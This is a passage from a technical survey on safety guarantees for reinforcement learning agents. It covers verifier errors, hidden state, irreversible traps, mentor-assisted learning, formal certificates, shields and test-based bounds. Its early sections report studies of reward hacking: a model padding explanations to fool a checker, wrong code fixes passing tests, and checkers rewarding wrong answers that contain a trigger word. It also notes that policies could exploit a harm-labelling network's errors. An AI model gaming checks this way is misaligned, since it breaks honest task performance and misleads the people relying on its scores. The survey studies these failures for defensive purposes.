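For mathematics and code, a program can often compute the reward. If the program checks exactly what people want, a guarantee of near-optimal reward is also a guarantee of near-optimal performance. Proof checkers come closest to this. If a user accepts only proofs that the checker Lean has verified, those proofs are correct however the model was trained. But as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, Lean establishes only that the formal statement has been proved. That statement may not express the intended problem, and it may even be trivially true.

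Other checkers are less exact. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, report that programs for checking mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, often because of formatting. Software tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. In one study, an attacker found known-incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark.

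The error rate alone is a poor guide to how much reward errors harm training. One model scored 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% without errors. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more harmful. When a checker rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that two corrections to a checker could remove the same number of errors but lead to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

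In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. A model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. One imperfect checker tested only whether the cited reasons were sufficient for the decision, so it didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Its score from the checker reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87. The models were small and the rules artificial, but the experiment shows that the imperfect reward caused the decline.

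More data from the same checker can't reveal such errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that if a checker accepts a response, the training record is the same whether the response is right or wrong. No monitor that uses only this record can distinguish right from wrong among accepted responses, and no correction based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct responses. Independent audits of some accepted responses can provide the missing information. In the paper's experiment with a language model, using such audits to adjust the training updates reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

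## Hidden state and mistakes that cannot be undone

Even with a correct reward, most of the theorems so far assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment and can recover from its mistakes. Neither is true of a household robot, which can't see through closed doors and may fall down the stairs.

### Acting on incomplete observations

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state is hidden, and the agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state. Suppose the corridor robot is equally likely to be in cell 2 or cell 4. Its light sensor reads "bright" 80% of the time in cell 4 and 30% of the time in cell 2. After one bright reading, the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. The probabilities of being in each cell make up the robot's belief state. They depend on every earlier reading and move, so the best policy generally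 depends on the whole history.

Treating the belief state as the state of an ordinary MDP is difficult because beliefs vary continuously, and updating them exactly requires transition and observation probabilities that a learner doesn't have (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*).

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) reviews how hard tasks with hidden state can be. Even if every probability is known, computing the best policy is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Finding the best policy that ignores the history is still NP-hard.

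Learning can also take exponentially many episodes. R-MAX opened the earlier lock, which had 50 steps and three possible actions at each, within 153 episodes because it could observe when the lock jammed. Suppose the only hidden information is whether the lock has jammed, and this isn't revealed until the last step. Each episode then tests only one combination, so any algorithm has to try half of the 7 × 10^23 combinations on average.

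### When observations reveal enough

Liu and colleagues prove that learning takes only polynomially many episodes if the observations are "weakly revealing", meaning that any two mixtures of hidden states that share no state produce different distributions of observations. A number α measures how different these distributions are. If the lock clicks with a probability of 60% when working and 40% when jammed, α is 0.2. It would be 0 if the jam were silent and 1 if the agent could always hear it.

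The paper's algorithm, OMLE, keeps every model of the task that fits the data almost as well as the best one. Before each episode, it picks the model with the highest achievable return and follows that model's best policy. Its regret over K episodes is at most √K times a polynomial in H, 1/α, and the numbers of states, actions and observations. No algorithm can avoid some dependence on 1/α.

A similar guarantee holds if single observations are not revealing but sequences of m observations are. In the worst case, the number of samples must then grow at least as fast as A^(m−1), where A is the number of actions. With 10 actions and sequences of 10 observations, A^(m−1) is a billion.

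This result doesn't carry over to large networks. The bound grows with the number of possible observations, which is 2^10,000 for the camera in earlier sections. OMLE also takes too much computation, because a direct implementation needs time exponential in HS²A + HSO, where H is the number of steps, S the number of hidden states, A the number of actions and O the number of observations. For ten steps, five hidden states, two actions and two observations, that exponent is 600, ignoring constants.

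### What memory changes

Practitioners usually give the network a memory, either a window of recent observations or an internal summary that it updates at each step. The memory lets the network represent policies that depend on the past, but it doesn't add information to the observations. The lower bound for the silent lock applies even to an agent that remembers everything.

A short window is enough if old information stops mattering. Huang and colleagues express this as filter stability: if two histories agree on the last ℓ steps, the resulting beliefs differ by at most (1−ρ)^ℓ, for some ρ between 0 and 1. Treating the window as the state then changes the optimal value by at most

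2r/(1−γ)² × (1−ρ)^ℓ

where r is the largest reward. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, a window of 94 steps brings this error down to 1, compared with a largest possible return of 100. Even with two actions and two observations, there are about 4 × 10^56 different windows of that length, so a table is out of the question.

Huang and colleagues therefore use a deep network to estimate the values. They prove that regret against the best history-dependent policy grows more slowly than time, and they train on the agent's own sequential data instead of assuming independent samples. The proof assumes both filter stability and concentrability, so it still requires good coverage. The algorithm keeps the network's weights within a fixed distance of their random starting values, which limits how much the network can learn.

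Filter stability fails for the silent lock, where a wrong action at step 1 still matters at step 50. It also fails for a robot that is told only once, at the start of a long job, which room to go to. A network with a longer memory could retain the instruction, but there is less theory for such networks. According to *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier theory covered specific mechanisms such as fixed windows and moving averages. The paper extends that theory to linear recurrent networks, but not to the transformers used in language models.

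A language model that writes a single response sees the whole state, because the state is just the text so far. Once it uses tools, the state includes files it hasn't opened and websites that other people can change.

### Diameter and traps

An MDP is communicating if, from every state, some policy can reach every other state. Its diameter is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the MDP is not communicating, its diameter is infinite.

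A finite diameter can still be too large for the regret bound to be useful. Suppose the corridor's episodes never end, and the robot can fall down a stairwell, where it waits a million steps on average for someone to rescue it. The diameter is then about a million, and the regret bound for UCRL2 is vacuous for the first 4 × 10^18 steps. If nobody ever rescues the robot, the stairwell is a trap and the bound is infinite.

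No algorithm can guarantee vanishing average regret if traps are possible and it has no prior information about them. Suppose an agent faces two identical doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to a reward of 0. The agent can't go back after choosing, and it gets no reward for waiting outside. Let p be the probability that it opens the left door. This probability is the same whichever door is good, because the agent learns nothing before it chooses. Over T steps, its expected regret is at least about pT if the right door is good and (1−p)T if the left door is good. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, regardless of how much computation the agent uses or how good its network is.

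Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the MDP is communicating or that the agent returns to the start after each episode. PAC-MDP bounds instead compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. An agent that opens the wrong door is then counted as making only one mistake. With γ = 0.99, that mistake lowers its return by about 100, but it counts the same as one that lowers its return by just over the permitted shortfall ε.

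*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that something untested is better. For any event, with probability 1, the agent either causes it at some point or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes that no policy can earn close to the maximum reward forever, and it doesn't bound how long the outcome takes. It doesn't apply to a trained network that has stopped exploring, but such a network has no guarantee of approaching optimal behaviour either.

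### Asking a mentor

The two-door problem becomes easy if the agent can ask someone who knows which door is good. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that the agent also needs a way to decide when to ask. The paper contrasts this approach with methods that work without help, which assume that the agent knows a safe policy in advance, periodically returns to the start, and observes the safety costs.

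*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound for tasks with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. At each step the agent may ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. The agent never observes rewards. Its regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus its own total. An agent that opens the wrong door when the mentor would have opened the right one therefore has regret of almost T.

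The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and isn't too complex. The theorem also assumes local generalization, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar state, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the mentor's action for the current state by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. Without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for simple classes of mentor policies.

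The algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers.
2. It looks through the states in which it previously asked because they were unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one where the mentor took that action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks and does what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. At random times it also asks a question to improve its predictions.

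A wrong prediction can therefore do only limited harm, because the mentor took the same action in a nearby state. A smaller threshold makes the agent safer but means more questions. With the best choice of threshold, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions of the state. The share of steps on which the agent asks therefore goes to zero, but very slowly when n is large. The table leaves out constants and all other factors.

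| Dimensions of the state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 |
| 10,000 (one per camera pixel) | 99.9% | 10^40,004 |

These are upper bounds, and a good encoding of the images could have far fewer than 10,000 dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear for large n and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a dataset of the mentor's behaviour could greatly reduce the number of questions.

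### Delegative reinforcement learning

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an algorithm that can do much better than its mentor, which can't be expected of an agent that copies its mentor. The algorithm requires a mentor that never takes an action that enters a trap and that, in every state, has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it lets the mentor act and updates its beliefs. In the two-door task, neither door passes this check at first. The agent delegates once, sees which door the mentor opens,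 and discards the other hypothesis.

Regret, as a share of the largest possible reward, shrinks as (1−γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows as 1/(1−γ)^(1/4). For a horizon of 100 million steps, these terms are 1% and 100. But the other factors are large. Even ignoring a constant, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon reaches about 500 million steps if there are 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, a 10% chance that the mentor acts optimally, and a value of 10 for Kosoy's measure of how much recoverable mistakes reduce reward. The theorem also requires finitely many states and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. A large network has no such list, so it can't carry out the safety check.

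### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption of finitely many states. Their agent takes its most probable world models, in order, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. It defers to a mentor if the mentor's policy might have a much higher return, or if every policy has a worst-case return of zero.

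In the limit, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it queries the mentor goes to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives more reward, the agent learns to favour that one.

The safety theorem covers any event that a program in a chosen complexity class can recognise, even if nobody has described it. With high probability, the agent never causes such an event unless it has happened before. The proof uses a model identical to the real world except that all rewards are zero after the event. Until the event happens, no data can distinguish this model from the true one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

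The chance of failure is at most (1−β)/(c × w), where w is the initial weight of the true model and c is the weight of the modified model divided by w. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping this bound at 1% requires 1−β to be 10^−11. The agent would have to take into account models that it considers almost certainly false. It would also avoid good events that are unprecedented, such as curing a disease for the first time, unless the mentor took the decisive step. Cohen and Hutter state that their agent is intractable except with very simple classes of models, and they give no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

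### Are regret bounds the right aim?

Kosoy's wider research agenda treats a regret bound as part of the definition of intelligence, and as a guarantee of alignment if the reward is right. Since no agent can have such a bound in every environment with traps, the agenda needs an assumption that excludes some environments. Kosoy has speculated that humanity survived partly because it lives in an environment where a small group can rarely destroy everything, so each human life resembles one episode of learning.

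In an online discussion of the agenda, a critic argued that an algorithm that is safe only in favourable environments isn't safe to run in ours. People avoid nuclear war by thinking ahead, and they can't test theories of deterrence by trial and error. The critic would keep both versions of the two-door problem and have the agent act on its best beliefs, without requiring it to eventually do well in every environment.

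Kosoy replied that acting on beliefs can go badly wrong in the actual world. An agent that thinks lifting its left arm might send it to hell will never lift that arm, and so will never learn that doing so is harmless. Early experimenters with electricity also couldn't prove their experiments were safe. In Kosoy's view, a theory of intelligence should explain why agents succeed in this world, not only on average over imagined ones.

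For a deployed agent, the critic's objection is stronger. Nobody has shown that the world is favourable in the required sense, so a regret bound that assumes this can't establish that the agent is safe. But acting on beliefs doesn't guarantee safety either. If the agent considers both doors equally likely to be good, it still has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong one. In either case, the agent needs knowledge from somewhere other than its own trial and error.

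### What a deployed agent would need

The mentor has to be reliable in the situations the agent reaches. In the same discussion, the critic gave the example of an AI system building a nuclear reactor that asks for help from someone who doesn't understand reactors. A person who acts safely alone may not act safely when taking over partway through another agent's plan. Kosoy proposed that the mentor and the AI record their reasoning in a shared diary, but hadn't yet analysed this formally. The mentor also has to answer in time, which a human can't do for a robot that must react within a tenth of a second.

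The agent must also recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure distances between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains a major open problem. As with coverage in offline learning, distances between a network's features are only a proxy for the distances that matter. Even small error rates matter when mistakes are irreversible. If an agent meets 1,000 dangerous unfamiliar situations and its detector independently catches each with 99.9% probability, the chance that it misses at least one is 63%. With a more sensitive detector, the agent would miss fewer but ask more questions.

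Hidden state makes this problem worse. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state. Suppose a surgical robot's inputs don't include allergies, and it receives identical inputs for two patients, one of whom is allergic to a drug. The distance between the two cases is zero, so once the robot has seen the other patient, even a perfect detector would treat the allergic patient as familiar, and the robot could give the drug without asking.

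## Certificates computed for a trained network

The guarantees in the previous section depend on how an agent learns and when it asks for help. A certificate for a trained network depends only on the network's parameters and a description of the situations the network may face, so it doesn't require realizability, Bellman completeness or coverage, and it holds even if the training code had a bug. The certificates in this section show that a policy avoids certain states or reaches a goal. Unlike the policy certificates for small state spaces, they rarely bound how far the policy falls short of the best one.

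### Checking a single decision

Single-step verification determines whether any input in a given set produces an output in a forbidden set. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot that measures distances with a laser scanner and can move forward, left or right. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the robot must not move forward. The input set contains every reading within a small margin of the true one, to allow for sensor noise. If "forward" never gets the highest score on this set, no noise within that margin can make the robot drive into the obstacle at that moment.

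The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers computed a table of scores by dynamic programming on an MDP, then trained 45 networks to imitate the table, which reduced the memory needed from more than 2 GB to under 3 MB. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Because the networks only approximate the table, a proof that the table is optimal doesn't apply to them.

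One safety property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks satisfy this property, and found counterexamples to a different property in some of them. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing can't do. It doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on what they do next.

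### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Bound propagation calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Suppose a tiny network has one input x between 0 and 1, and the score for turning exceeds the score for moving forward by

margin = 0.6 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

Both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4. This bound is inconclusive because it allows a negative margin, which would make the robot move forward. The bound is loose because it combines a first term of 0, which requires x = 0, with a second term of 1, which requires x = 1.

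Branch-and-bound splits the input range and tries again:

- For x between 0 and 0.5, the second term is 0, so the margin is at least 0.6.
- For x between 0.5 and 1, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.1.

The margin is positive in both halves, which completes the proof. Modern verifiers pass linear formulas instead of fixed ranges from layer to layer, which preserves some of the dependencies between units and reduces the number of splits. They can also split on whether a particular ReLU unit is active.

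The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs or ReLU units. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, but cutting each pixel of a 10,000-pixel camera image the same way gives 10^10,000 boxes. Splitting on the 300 ReLU units of an ACAS Xu network could produce up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90, although most units are always on or always off within a small input region.

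Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, because these networks can encode any Boolean formula. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 when at least one is. Such units can be combined into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy the formula, with a few more units to handle inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to determine quickly whether any given formula can be satisfied. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify.

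### How the tools compare

Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on ACAS Xu and on policies for several simulated tasks, including CartPole (four inputs) and LunarLander (eight inputs). Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu. On the other tasks, tools based on bound propagation, such as α,β-CROWN, scaled better with the number of properties than exact solvers did.

Some tools map all the inputs on which a policy chooses a forbidden action, which helps engineers decide where to retrain or override it. Exact mapping is even harder than finding one counterexample, so most tools approximate the map. The table shows some of the survey's results for a vertical collision-avoidance network and for a policy that steers an aircraft back into formation.

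| Tool | Task | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact method | Collision avoidance | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | Collision avoidance | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| RF-ProVe | Collision avoidance | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| PREMAP | Formation flying | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| RF-ProVe | Formation flying | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe is fast because it allows a small error and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. A map that misses a tenth of the unsafe region is useful for debugging, but it can't prove that the remaining inputs are safe.

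### Certificates over time

A policy can make an acceptable choice at every step and still end up in a dangerous state. To rule this out, one can look for a function V of the state that works like a measure of remaining danger or distance.

Suppose a robot moves along a straight corridor with a charger at position 0 and a stairwell 3 metres away on each side. It starts within 2 metres of the charger, and its goal is to get within 10 cm. At each step the policy moves it half the remaining distance, so its next position is 0.5x. The function V(x) = "distance from the charger" then meets three conditions:

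- At every starting position, V is at most 2.
- At every unsafe position, V is at least 3.
- Wherever V is at most 2 and the robot has not reached the goal, V falls by at least 0.05 in the next step.

Since V starts at or below 2 and can't rise, the robot never reaches a stairwell. A function that proves safety in this way is a barrier function. Since V also falls by at least 0.05 at each step, the robot must eventually reach the goal. A function that proves convergence in this way is a Lyapunov function. The conditions guarantee arrival within (2 − 0.1)/0.05 = 38 steps, while the real robot needs at most five.

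Each condition concerns at most one step, but together they cover episodes of any length. A single-step verifier can check them when V is a neural network, provided it also has the equations for how the state changes. In continuous time, the third condition becomes a limit on the rate of change of V.

The proof applies to the real robot only if those equations are accurate enough. If the motor were 4.5 times as strong as the model assumes, each move would overshoot and the next position would be −1.25x. A robot starting at 2 metres would reach a stairwell in two steps, even though the certificate is valid for the model. If instead the position sensor is off by up to 5 cm, each move changes by at most 2.5 cm. The guaranteed fall in V then shrinks from 0.05 to 0.025, but the proof still works.

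### Training a policy and its certificate together

For a neural policy, nobody knows in advance which V will work, so researchers usually train V as a second network. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train the policy and V until the conditions hold on a sample of states.
2. Run a verifier to search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state or others near it to the training data and return to step 1.
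4. If it proves that there is none, stop.

The loop may never finish. It also trains a new network that is easier to certify, instead of certifying the one an engineer already has.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, applied this loop to a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another while obeying a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. The state has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity, and the equations of motion are known. The policy has two hidden layers of 20 units each, and the certificate has two of 30. The policy has 562 parameters, so a language model with a billion parameters is almost two million times larger.

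The ordinary version of the loop succeeded only for the smallest starting region, where the spacecraft starts at most 1 metre from the target in each direction. Fixing the value of V in advance for goal states and unsafe states extended this to 3 metres. Beyond that, every run reached the 12-hour limit. The solution was a chain of policies, each with its own certificate. The first policy docks from nearby, the second brings the spacecraft from further away into the region where the first is certified to work, and so on. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction and took about 5.7 hours.

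The guarantee of docking sets only a loose limit on the time taken, because V had to fall by only 10^−7 per step. If V stayed between 0 and 1 until docking, this would guarantee docking within 10 million steps. In simulations, similar networks without certificates took 50 to 60 steps on average to dock.

To make a spacecraft docking task verifiable, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*) reduced the network's hidden layers from 256 units to 20 and the starting distance from 150 metres to 5. Verifying the original network was slow and often produced counterexamples, such as a path that first led steadily away from the target. They also changed the reward, which made the paths more direct. Even then, one of their methods proved only that the spacecraft gets closer or slows down within 12 steps, which isn't enough to show that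 it docks.

### Larger regions and more dimensions

A region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system is certain to reach its target. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained policies and certificates to make this region as large as possible. They used a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which describes a function that is below 1 exactly where the system reaches the target. In the first stage, they used their current estimate of this function to choose training states inside and outside the region, and expanded the training area whenever successful paths left it. In the second stage, they searched for counterexamples and retrained.

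The regions were 5 to 150,000 times larger by volume than those of earlier methods, but the largest improvements don't have a complete formal proof.

| System | State dimensions | Volume compared with the best earlier method | How Li and colleagues checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracking | 2 | 5 times | Formal proof in about 4 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 330 times | Formal proof in 21 hours |
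| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | 150,000 times | Search that found no counterexamples |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No earlier result | Over a million simulated flights |

Volume exaggerates the difference in high dimensions, since a region 7.3 times as wide in each of six dimensions has about 150,000 times the volume. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, a verifier took 58 hours to prove that the system never leaves a smaller region once inside it. For the 12-dimensional quadrotor, longer searches often still found violations of the Lyapunov condition, so the successful simulations don't amount to a certificate. The formal proofs also exclude a tiny region around the target. They guarantee that the system enters this region and stays there, but not that it settles exactly on the target.

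### Contraction and a robot doing a handstand

A system is contracting if any two of its paths move closer together at an exponential rate. The corridor robot is contracting, because robots starting at 2 metres and 1 metre are 1 metre apart, then 50 cm, then 25 cm. For more complicated systems, the measure of distance may have to vary with the state. *ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to supply such a measure while PPO trains the policy. Training penalises violations of the contraction condition on states that occur in simulation.

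They applied the method to a four-legged robot doing a handstand on a moving platform. The state includes the robot's joint angles and velocities and the position and velocity of its centre of mass. The policy is much larger than the docking policy, with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. The distance network has layers of 128 and 64. The robot stayed inside a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres, even in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second that were absent from training. The paper's table shows no failures for the method in 2,500 episodes and a 99% failure rate for plain PPO, but its text gives failure rates of 10% for the method and 89% for PPO.

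The paper describes the policy as certified, but its main theorem has a sign error. Proving contraction at a rate α means showing that a sum that includes +α is negative. The published bound subtracts α instead, so faster contraction appears easier to prove. By that formula, the system dx/dt = x − x³ would count as contracting between −1 and 1 with α = 5, even though points starting at 0.1 and −0.1 move apart, towards 1 and −1. With the sign corrected, no term in the bound is negative, so the sum can't be negative and the theorem can't certify any policy.

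Even a correct version would cover only the region the robot visited in training, and would assume the robot never leaves it. The robot's stability is therefore supported only by experiments, which are good evidence that the penalty helps but do not prove it.

### Shields and wrappers

Engineers can add a program called a shield instead of proving that a network behaves well. The shield checks each action the network chooses before the robot carries it out, and replaces any that would break a safety rule. The network can be any size, because the shield needs nothing from it except the chosen action.

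A shield has to act while recovery is still possible. If a robot is moving at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop. A shield that only checks whether the next step leads into the stairwell would act too late. The shield therefore needs a description of the states from which the robot can still stay safe, which a barrier function can provide.

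Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, compare several approaches with their own method, CALF-Wrapper.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex or shield | The system obeys a formal safety rule | A monitor and a certified backup controller, or a model and a formal rule |
| Predictive safety filter | The system stays within limits on states and actions | A model, and an optimisation problem to solve at each step |
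| CALF-Wrapper | The system reaches a goal and stays there | A fallback controller that already does this, and a value estimate for the learned policy |

At each step, CALF-Wrapper uses the value estimate and a random number to choose between the learned policy and the fallback. It doesn't need a model of the environment or further training. In four simulated tasks, it reached the goal as often as possible while performing well. But it doesn't prevent safety violations along the way, so a robot could drive through a flower bed to reach the charger.

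All these methods avoid verifying the network by requiring that something else be verified. For example, a shield for a household robot relies on accurate measurements of where people are and a correct model of how the robot brakes. A backup controller also has to exist. A slow robot on a flat floor can usually stop safely, but a drone can't just switch off its motors. Marzari and colleagues report that shields with guarantees have worked mainly in small tasks with discrete states.

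### Where the methods stop

Long horizons are difficult for reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could be in after each step. Suppose a verifier is given only that the corridor robot is between 1 and 2 metres from the charger. The policy then halves that distance, moving the robot between 0.5 and 1 metre closer. If the verifier treats the position and the move as independent, it calculates that the robot will be between 0 and 1.5 metres away, while the true range is 0.5 to 1 metre. With each step, the width of the calculated range grows by 50%, while that of the true range halves. After ten steps, the calculated range is 58 metres wide and the true one about 1 millimetre. Better methods keep track of how the move depends on the position, but some error usually remains and can build up. Mandal and colleagues tried several reachability methods on the docking task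 without success.

Lyapunov and barrier functions avoid this growth, but they require a description of how the state changes. For a policy that uses a camera, that description must predict the image the camera will produce from every position, in any light and with any objects in view. A verifier can check small changes to the pixels of one image, but those don't include the changes caused by a person walking into view.

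A recurrent network's action also depends on its memory, so a verifier needs to know which memory states can occur. Marzari and colleagues explain that the usual approximations include states that can't occur, which can cause false alarms. Transformers are also difficult to verify because their attention mechanism isn't piecewise linear, as a ReLU network is, and because their input length varies.

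Even a perfect verifier would need a formal definition of what to check. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logic, a language for such definitions. In one example, a robot must keep visiting two offices, never enter a busy conference room, and eventually go to the break room. A program can evaluate this rule because each state has labels such as "in the conference room" and "conference room busy".

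Nobody has comparable labels for "gives harmful advice" or "manipulates the user". A second network could supply them, but a proof would then show only that the policy never produces anything the second network labels as harmful. A policy could meet that condition by exploiting the second network's errors, as can happen with learned rewards. Formal methods can still help with the parts of a language model's behaviour that have exact definitions, such as whether a program the model controls can delete certain files.

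### Monotone systems

Verification is much easier for monotone systems, in which raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. Traffic is often monotone, because more cars on a road now don't lead to fewer cars later. If overcrowding is the danger, it is enough to check the most crowded case in each group of states. When a group is a box in 1,000 dimensions, that case is just one of the box's 2^1,000 corners.

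In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) used this to compute barrier certificates for systems with up to 13,659 dimensions. The largest, a network of coupled oscillators based on a power grid, took 13 minutes and 13,666 simulator queries. A traffic network with 1,000 dimensions took 9 minutes and about 151,000 queries. The two earlier methods they tested either didn't finish within 12 hours or ran out of memory.

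The method doesn't need equations, but the system must be monotone and the simulator accurate. Every state above an unsafe one must also be unsafe. This fits a limit on traffic density but not the corridor with two stairwells, where −3 is unsafe and the higher position 0 is safe. When there is a policy to certify, the method trains a monotone network alongside the certificate, so it can't check an arbitrary existing network. Alavi and colleagues note that one can embed any system in a larger monotone one, but such embeddings typically track an upper and a lower limit for each variable, which can bring back the loose ranges of reachability analysis.

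### Certificates written by language models

Language models can also write the certificates. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a formula for V and, if the task requires one, a formula for the policy. Automated solvers then try to prove each condition. If they can't, a language model writes a proof for the proof checker Lean. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the model, which proposes a new certificate. The language model's mistakes don't make the result unsound, because a solver or Lean must verify each condition.

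LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 tasks, compared with 57 when it used only solvers and 60 when it used only Lean. Solvers were much faster where they worked, and Lean was most useful for equations that contain functions such as cosines. Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five earlier methods. Of the 51 tasks that at least one of these methods supports, the earlier methods had verified 19 under their own conditions, some of which allow small numerical errors or ignore states near the target. Only 11 passed under the exact conditions, while LLM2Cert verified 40.

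These results are for systems with known equations, most of which have fewer than five dimensions. The policies are short formulas instead of neural networks. One sets a control input to −x/(1 + x²). For a task this simple, it may be better to have a large language model write a small controller that Lean can check than to verify a network that controls the system directly. The proof covers the controller, but not the language model that wrote it.

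## Test-based bounds and distribution shift

The certificates in the previous section require a description of how the environment changes. Testing only requires a way to run the policy, so it works for networks of any size, including language models that use tools. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because it only puts an upper bound on how often the policy fails, and it holds only for situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

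### The rule of three

Suppose an engineer freezes a policy, runs it on n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this clean record is

(1−p)^n ≤ e^(−pn)

The right-hand side falls to 5% when pn is log 20, or about 3, so if p were above 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%. The engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The derivation doesn't involve the size of the network, realizability, coverage or the training algorithm.

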